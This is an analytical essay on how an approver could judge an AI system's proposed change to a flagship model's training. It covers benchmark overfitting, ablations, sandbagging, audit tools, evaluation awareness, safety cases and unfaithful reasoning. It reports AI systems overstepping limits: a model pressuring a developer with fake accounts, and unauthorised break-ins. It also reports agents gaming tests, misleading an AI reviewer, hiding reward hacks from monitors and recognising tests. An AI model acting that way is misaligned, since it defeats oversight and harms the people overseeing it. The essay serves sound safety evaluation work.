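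Fresh questions are less useful when they share a flaw with the old ones. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examines systems that rewrite their own scaffolds to do better on benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the scaffolds improved almost as much on the test set as on the tasks used in the search, even though the test set included task types that were absent from the search. Yet 89 per cent of the gain came from overfitting, with scaffolds exploiting peculiarities of the benchmark. Some contained ready-made solutions, and a few no longer used the language model at all. Wen and colleagues similarly found that shortcuts in mathematics and coding kept working on test questions that were harder or came from other sources. Someone therefore has to read the winning method and test it on data that other people built in a different way.

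### What caused the rise

Even if the small model did improve by five points, the step labels may not be the reason, because the new method might also involve longer training or more varied problems. An ablation tests this by removing one component at a time and training again. If a run with the same extra training but the old labels scores 65, the step labels account for only one of the five points. Another useful run would shuffle the step labels at random. If the gain remains, the information in the labels cannot have produced it.

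Ablations can mislead when two components do the same job. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both would eliminate the gain. The old method must also receive as much tuning as the new one. An AI system that spends a week tuning its own method and an hour tuning the old one will exaggerate the difference, even if unintentionally.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) shows how an ablation can overturn an obvious explanation. An automatic optimiser rewrote the agent's instructions, and the agent's score improved more on the validation questions than on fresh ones. Selection bias was a better explanation for this gap than memorised answers, since the optimiser had chosen between versions of the instructions using few questions and an unreliable judge. Some of the new instructions did contain memorised answers, such as the name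 of a company's product, but the ablation showed that these did not raise the score even on the questions they came from.

A full set of ablations is often impractical. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research campaign of several weeks in which a randomised comparison was not feasible. Instead, the researchers looked at what happened as they added each agent. Progress had stalled until they added agents to review and repair code, and it rose again when they added a critic. This pattern fits the claim that the new agents caused the gains, but other things could have changed during those weeks. The evidence for the repair agent is more direct, because it fixed 14 bugs in its first pass. One of them would have run a job meant for eight chips on a single chip for more than ten hours.

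### From the small model to the flagship

A change's effect in a small trial can reverse in a larger one. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent designed image-recognition models, first with about 5.8 million weights and ten image categories, then with 22 million weights and a hundred categories. Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the small setting and raised it by 0.77 points in the larger one. The agent carried over its earlier choices without checking them until a person told it to check. The paper recommends recording the setting in which each finding held and retesting the most important ones whenever the setting changes.

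The model's size and the number of categories changed together in that experiment, so size may not explain the reversal. A flagship model also differs from a trial model in several ways, including its data, earlier training and existing skills. A strong model may already detect most of its own mistakes, in which case training it on step labels would help little.

Trials at several sizes give some warning of this. If step labels add five points to a model with one billion weights, three points at four billion and one point at 16 billion, the developer should expect little or nothing from a much larger flagship. A steady gain across sizes would be more encouraging, but the flagship's gain would still be a forecast. Small trials can also lead a developer to discard good ideas. Wen and colleagues found that methods involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might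 work on more capable ones.

### Abilities outside the proposal

An AI system that optimizes a single score has little reason to report anything else. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, researchers gave their agent several measures, explained why each mattered and checked its work between runs. These steps reduced its fixation on the main measure, but the agent still never questioned whether that measure was the right one.

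For the labelling proposal, the approver should ask what else a model could do if it were better at finding faulty steps. It might also get better at finding security flaws in software or correcting a failed laboratory procedure, and a mathematics benchmark would detect neither improvement. Other abilities can get worse, and even *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later study that did look for such damage, checked only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following.

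The developer should run its whole set of capability tests, including those for dangerous abilities, on the old and new models. Some differences will probably appear by chance. If a change has no effect and the developer runs 100 independent tests, about five will show a difference that is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A surprising result is a reason to test that ability again with new questions, but the developer should treat a result that suggests a dangerous ability as real until the second test is done.

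### Gains that tests miss

Selection bias makes a change look better than it is, but other errors lead people to underestimate what a model can do. Those errors are more dangerous for an approver, who can mistake a large gain in capability for a small one.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its full ability, for example by finding good prompts, tools and settings. If the developer spent months tuning prompts for the old model and uses them unchanged on the new one, the new model may seem hardly any better. Wen and colleagues suspect that weak elicitation explains their result on Sonnet 4. They had the model choose between two replies without reasoning first, so the trial is only weak evidence that the method does not work.

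A model may also underperform deliberately, for instance because a high score on a dangerous task would delay its release. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review also found many cases of cheating, which would raise scores. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence that the results were not misleading. This evidence is useful but indirect, since it depends on what the model writes and what its developer discloses. Another check is to train a copy of the model on a few correct answers. If its score on other questions of the same kind jumps, it probably had the ability already.

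A saturated test, one on which the best models get nearly everything right, can also fail to show a gain. If 4 per cent of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 96 per cent. Two models that score 95 and 96 per cent could then differ greatly on harder problems.

METR's measurements show how quickly saturation can happen. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* described the tasks behind this measure as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so a successor with twice the horizon would have fallen well inside that range. Some of the human times were also guesses,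 since METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

Comparisons between models' time horizons are more reliable than the absolute figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated rate of progress changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An approver can therefore put more trust in a finding that one model's horizon is twice another's than in a finding that a model's horizon is 24 hours.

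METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's original plot at four months. At that rate, models would catch up with tasks four times as long in eight months. Replacing the tests is also expensive. The online essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost more than a million dollars.

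Progress is even harder to measure on tasks without checkable answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This suggests real progress, but an approver could not use such coarse ratings to determine how much a particular training change had added. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

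High test scores don't guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the organisation's standard for employees.

Outside evaluators sometimes rely on very little evidence. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". The judgment rested mainly on one task, named after a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on information from Anthropic. It may well be right, but it applies to the whole model and provides little evidence about which of the many changes behind the model produced the gain.

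### How much evidence is enough

Small trials can justify a larger trial of the labelling method. The proposing system should list every scheme it tried, and someone else should hold the fresh questions and run the final comparison. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between the methods' average scores over eight runs each would have a standard error of one point (2 × √(2/8)). A gain of five points on fresh questions would then be very hard to attribute to luck, while a gain of two would be borderline. The developer should also run the ablations and repeat the comparison at three or more model sizes.

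*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* suggests an extra check that requires few resources. A fresh agent receives the training data and a short description of the method, but not the validation data or the original code. If the gain came from quirks of the validation set, the new agent should fail to reproduce it.

The developer has to measure the size of the gain again at full scale, because results from small models can only forecast it. It cannot train a flagship model eight times, but it can test a change to post-training without repeating pretraining, by training one copy of a pretrained checkpoint on the old labels and another on the new ones. With only one pair of runs, chance could account for more of the measured difference, although the variation between smaller runs gives a rough idea of how much.

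If even one pair is too expensive, the approver could reasonably let the run go ahead with the benefit unproven, provided the risks are acceptable even without that benefit. An unnoticed dangerous ability could do far more damage than wasting money on a method that adds nothing, so small-scale tests can't replace the tests of what else the model can do. The developer has to run these on the final weights, with its best prompts and tools and the largest run-time budget its staff will use.

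## Establishing the alignment of the new model

Even if the gain in mathematics is well established, the step labels may have taught the flagship model to write steps that only look sound. An approver would want evidence that the new model behaves acceptably in tests and in ordinary use, including when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. The approver would also want to know that the model has no hidden aim carried over from the system that designed its training. That system could plant an aim deliberately or pass one on accidentally through data it wrote.

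Developers cannot observe a model's aims directly, so they have to infer them from its behaviour, its internal activity, and the records of its training and use.

### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test puts a model in a situation and records what it does, and the most informative result is a failure. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious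 code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The nine runs are enough to show that the model sometimes goes beyond an exercise in this way, although the rate is uncertain (21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 per cent).

Passing every test only puts an upper limit on the new model's failure rate. Suppose the model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.001. So at 95 per cent confidence, the tests rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. In general, the upper limit after *n* clean tests is roughly 3/*n*. The results of the 3,000 tests are therefore consistent with up to about 10,000 failures in ten million uses. That might be tolerable if the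 failures were rude replies, but not if they were attempts to sabotage research. Lowering the limit to one failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million clean tests.

The real limit on the failure rate is usually higher. If the 3,000 tests are a hundred variations on each of 30 scenarios, and a model that handles one variation nearly always handles the others, the evidence is closer to 30 tests and the limit is about 10 per cent. Even with 3,000 independent tests, a grader that misses 40 per cent of failures raises the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 600. The tests must also resemble real use, because the research on emergent misalignment found models that failed only when a prompt resembled their training data.

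### Automated audits

Writing thousands of varied tests by hand is slow, so developers have AI systems write them. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one model as an auditor and another as a judge. A person writes a short instruction, called a seed, that names a kind of misbehaviour. The auditor invents a scenario that might provoke that misbehaviour and acts it out in a conversation with the model under test. The judge then reads the transcript and scores it.

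*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) used Petri with a separate seed for each of ten failures. In the seed for jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise, the auditor's task was to invent a new disguise, such as a role-play or a false claim of authority. The judge scored each conversation by its worst moment, from 1 for a clear refusal to 10 for concrete help.

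Since the auditor writes fresh scenarios, a model cannot pass by memorising the questions. But Petri finds only the misbehaviour that somebody thought to describe or that the auditor happens to provoke. The main audits in this study lasted one, three or five turns, so they could not reveal a failure that develops over days of work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge. If that model has a blind spot, it may fail both to provoke a problem and to recognise it.

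### The blind auditing experiment

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a hidden aim and tested whether four teams of auditors could discover it without being told what it was.

"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" describes how researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden aim. They first trained it on artificial documents about made-up flaws in the grading models used for reinforcement learning, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the graders and not just a list of habits. Further training taught it to conceal this aim.

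Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they searched the data, tried unusual prompts and studied the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would, and did not find it. One team's failure doesn't prove that access made the difference, since that team may have been less lucky. Still, an approver who can only chat with the new model has the same access as the team that failed.

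The three successes may also make the auditors look more capable than they are. The training data contained documents about the flaws that the model had learned to exploit, and an aim that arose by accident would leave no such documents. People in an auditing game also have good reason to think there is something to find, while an approver examining a new flagship model has no such assurance and will find it harder to know when to stop looking.

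### Inspecting internal activity

Newer tools depend less on the training data. At each step, a neural network produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn these into readable text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers accurately, so the description has to contain information about what was happening inside the model.

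Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark in which an AI agent must investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents using the method did better than agents with other tools, and they could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. They still needed access to the model's activations, which a customer does not have.

This training does not reward a description for being true, so the two copies could in principle settle on one that is false but still useful for rebuilding the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, and an approver should treat a worrying description as a lead to follow. A harmless description is weaker evidence, because the tool may have left something out.

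### Records of training and use

Records of a model's behaviour may contain misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search overlooked a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident in them.

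Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence that similar break-ins were rare, but it provides almost no evidence about lying or subtle sabotage, because Claude did not review transcripts without signs of internet access.

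### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It threatens all the behavioural evidence, because a model that can recognise tests could pass them by behaving well only when tested. Some evidence suggests that this awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the company's tests of the model, reported that the model misbehaved more in some tests when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested.

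The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a trial by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model commented on being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Counting such comments also underestimates how often the model believed it was being tested. In Anthropic's own audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed this but did not say so.

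Later models may be even harder to monitor. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which found the model much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports, based on AISI's pre-release testing, that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

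Suppose the model recognises a share *q* of the *n* = 3,000 clean tests and always behaves well when it recognises one. Only the remaining tests show how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate there rises from 3/*n* to 3/[*n*(1 − *q*)]. The table assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Highest failure rate in use that fits 3,000 clean tests | Failures in ten million uses |
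|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 100,000 |
| 99% | 10% | 1 million |
| All | No limit | Up to 10 million |

An approver does not know which row applies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The AISI incident led to such a dispute. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. The scores alone are consistent with both explanations, which would lead an approver to opposite conclusions.

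A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its records, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things that would be unacceptable in reality. An approver should therefore ask how the model behaves when it wrongly believes that it is in a test, as well as when it wrongly believes that it is not.

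### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues studied whether AI systems can fix alignment failures as well as look for them. The ten failures included deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and spent about half an hour training a small open model with two to seven billion weights. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, without showing the agent the questions.

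Chen and colleagues measured a method's success by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking, and 82 per cent for deception.

These gains might have come from learning the style of particular benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues ran several transfer tests. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Petri, which was not used to choose the methods, gave better scores for almost every failure and conversation length.

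Some of these tests were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, the unseen benchmark used a new setting, agents using tools. For power seeking, the test used unseen games from a benchmark that the agents had already been optimising. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal.

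The methods had side effects that the study's safeguard did not stop. The program rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, but each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. One drop of this size could be chance, but if the ten results were independent and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results were not fully independent, since they shared questions and some shared a base model, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss as chance. An approver who reads "no significant change" as "no change" could miss a decline in alignment in the same way.

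Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the developer has to run the alignment tests, like the capability tests, on the final weights.

### When the proposer optimises the approver's tests

A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues came closer to the situation an approver would face. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early checkpoint of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after its full alignment training.

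This time Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check. An approver who relied on it would see similar results for two models, although one had received far more alignment training than the other. The full training may well have prevented failures that the audit did not measure, so it would be rash to conclude that most of it was unnecessary. Chen and colleagues caution that their result covers only the ten failures, not overall alignment.

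A proposer can cause this problem without dishonesty, by keeping whichever data scores best. Data may score well because it makes the model more honest in general, because it makes the model more honest only in conversations that resemble Petri's, or because it teaches the model to recognise an audit. To guard against the last of these, Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that increased evaluation awareness, but this check works only for awareness that the developer can detect.

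Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also finds it hard to tell from companies' published results whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to game the alignment benchmarks.

An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main study (2.4 per cent) as involving cheating, some of them for more than one kind. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its proposal. One agent planned to defend a forbidden imitation of a test as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the 39 became a winning method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models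 may not.

The best protection is to withhold some tests from the proposer, as Chen and colleagues did with Petri in their main experiments. For the labelling proposal, someone independent of the proposing system could prepare mathematical arguments with persuasive errors, and similar material from law and medicine, and use this set only on the final model. The approver would need a new set after a few refusals, because each refusal gives the proposer some information, even without a score.

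### Safety cases and the absence of warning signs

An approver can accept a model unless tests produce a warning sign, or can require the developer to give positive reasons to think it is safe. The choice matters most when there is little evidence. A developer that runs few tests will find few warning signs, so the more lenient rule gives developers an incentive to test less.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, apply the stricter rule to AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. They describe four kinds of argument a developer could make:

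- **Inability.** The system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control.** Safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access would prevent one.
- **Trustworthiness.** The system could cause a catastrophe but will behave as intended.
- **Deference.** Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

Only the argument from trustworthiness requires the developer to establish the model's alignment directly. An argument from deference would be nearly circular if the adviser had also designed the model.

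Under the stricter rule, the approver will refuse some good proposals, because a developer may have a safe model and no way of proving it. For a change to a small, isolated model, that rule may be too strict, and an absence of warning signs may be enough. For a flagship model that will help design its successor, a mistaken approval could do much more damage than a delay.

Anthropic has published arguments of this type since October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published that month, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

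The August report combines several of Clymer and colleagues' arguments. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment. The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, the new models' own training, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic says that two of these make such misalignment "unlikely", that the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely".

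How much two lines of evidence together should reassure an approver depends on how independent they are. Suppose the approver starts by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is severely misaligned, and each line of evidence is five times as likely to show no problem if the model is aligned. If neither shows a problem and the two are independent, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. If a misaligned model that goes undetected by one always goes undetected by the other, it falls only to about 5 per cent. Evaluation awareness could create this kind of overlap, since it might distort both the assessment of a new model and the company's impression of earlier ones.

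### METR's review and the state of interpretability

Three METR researchers examined Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the company was probably right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

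Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight. It used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's March review of a similar report on Opus 4.6 had also used METR's own measurements of the model and some preliminary results from unreleased tests (METR, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

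If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each capability gain that a human approves weakens the argument for its safety. The previous model's good record does not make up for this, because a weaker model may never have had the opportunity to do serious harm. To keep the safety case as strong as before, the developer would need better safeguards or better evidence of alignment with each gain.

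Cotra doubts that structured arguments are the most urgent need. She thinks companies' claims about safety are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might undermine human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. The two approaches are compatible, since a safety case is only as good as its evidence. But her objection gives an approver reason to check how well the evidence supports a safety case, however well organised the document is.

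Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, once seemed the most promising source of better evidence. A full explanation of how a model works might reveal a hidden aim even if the model never acted on it. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from seeking such an explanation to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

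Anthropic's team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. It has had more success translating internal activity into text, and the company now monitors deployed models with systems based on such tools. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An approver can use them to look for particular problems, such as a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested, but cannot yet rely on them to establish that a model has no hidden aim. Until that changes, the approver of a flagship model would have to compensate for the missing evidence by imposing limits on what the model can access and do that work even if it is misaligned.

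## Whether the AI's stated reasons are its real reasons

An AI system's written reasons might provide some evidence about its aims that tests and interpretability tools cannot yet provide. In the labelling proposal, the system writes that step labels mark where the reasoning goes wrong, so training on them teaches the model to catch its mistakes earlier. An approver can find this reason convincing without knowing whether it is correct or whether it is why the system chose the method.

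### Plausible, true and faithful reasons

A justification is plausible if it convinces a competent reader, true if the change works in the way the justification describes, and faithful if it reports the considerations that actually produced the choice. If the system picked the highest-scoring of forty labelling schemes and only then wrote its explanation, the explanation may be true but is not faithful, because the system chose the scheme by its score. An explanation can also be faithful but false, as when a system accurately reports that it chose step labels because it expected them to help in a particular way, but they helped for a different reason.

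Human researchers are also sometimes wrong about why their methods work. In 2015 Ioffe and Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between the layers of a neural network during training. They believed that it sped up training by stabilising the distribution of values each layer receives. In 2018 Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added random noise that made the distributions unstable again, and the networks still trained about as well. By then the method was standard, but it seems to have worked for a different reason from the one its inventors gave.

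An AI's stated reasons can differ from its real ones without the AI lying. *MCAIR* (2026) studies agents that wrongly report a task as complete. It defines this failure as a mismatch between the report and the record of what the agent did, and does not treat the mismatch as evidence of intentional deception. False reports of actions are easier to detect than false reasons, because a record can contradict them, while no record directly shows why a system made a choice.

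### Whether an approver needs faithful reasons

One argument for requiring faithful reasons is that they reveal the system's aims. If the system picked a particular labelling model because that model's output would pass on a preference to the successor, the approver would want to know, even if the mathematics score was good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends monitoring written reasoning for intent to misbehave, but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and may not keep working. A system with a bad aim also has the most to gain from writing down a different one, so an innocent reason is weak evidence, unlike an incriminating one.

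Another argument is that people can use reasons to predict where a change will fail. If step labels help by locating errors, for example, they should help little on one-step problems. But such predictions depend on the reason being true, whether or not it is the AI's real reason. Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation was presumably sincere, but it would have led people to expect, wrongly, that the added noise would ruin training.

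The case against checking whether the stated reasons are the real ones draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, or how a scientist arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, or how evidence supports it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because experiments support it, regardless of the daydream. By the same reasoning, an approver could ignore why the system proposed step labels and judge the proposal only by the comparison runs.

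This is right about claims that experiments test directly, but it has two limits. How a result was found can change its meaning, since a five-point gain is much weaker evidence if it is the best of forty attempts. The designer's motives can also matter, as Kekulé's did not for the structure of benzene, because the designer of a training change could have built in something that no experiment tests for.

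| Claim | Do the system's real reasons matter? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The new model scores higher | No | Repeated runs on fresh questions |
| The gain will carry over to a larger model or another subject | No, but a true explanation helps | Tests of what the explanation predicts |
| The reported result is typical of what the system found | Yes | A complete record of its attempts |
| The change has no purpose beyond the stated one | Yes | The record, plus independent study of the data and the model |

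To approve faster code that gives identical output, an approver doesn't need the system's reasons. But a change to how a flagship model learns raises all four claims.

### The hint experiments

Researchers have tested whether models report what influenced them by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the early work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a cue such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion, a pattern in earlier answers and a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful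 ones, so a long explanation should not be taken as a sign of honesty.

Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that influenced their answer. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

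An approver, however, mostly reads finished proposals. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times and never mentioned one in its answer.

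These percentages are rough because Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear in text that doesn't acknowledge the hint, and because a model might have given some of the wrong answers without the hint. The gap between reasoning and answer is still too large and too one-sided to dismiss. An approver who reads only the proposal will probably miss influences that the working notes would reveal.

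Multiple-choice tests may understate how much a model's written reasoning would reveal in research, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down but can hardly plan a week of experiments that way. Young cites METR researchers who argue that written reasoning can be informative even when it is not strictly faithful. However, Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This is a concern because a research system looking for a higher score would have most use for helpful hints.

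### Google's training accident

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

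Hacking-related terms appeared 61 per cent less often in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also grew by 26 per cent, every 100 at the start would have become 126, and the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by the language of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the cheating got worse.

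In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning it. The exact figures may not carry over to larger models, but a similar effect is reasonable to expect elsewhere, because penalising an admission of hacking discourages the admission more directly than the hacking.

A system that learns from past approvals and refusals is under similar pressure. If approvers refuse proposals in which the system says it picked the best of forty scores, it may learn to leave out the forty attempts and justify the proposal with a theory instead. Partly for this reason, Google does not penalise its models for what they write in their reasoning. A developer could extend this policy to proposals by letting approvers read the reasoning but never training a system on decisions that depended on it.

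Reasoning may also become harder to read if some of it happens outside the usual sequence of steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposts a TechCrunch story, based on reporting by The Information, that OpenAI's Astra would reason this way using a technique called recurrent depth.

### Reports that do not match the work

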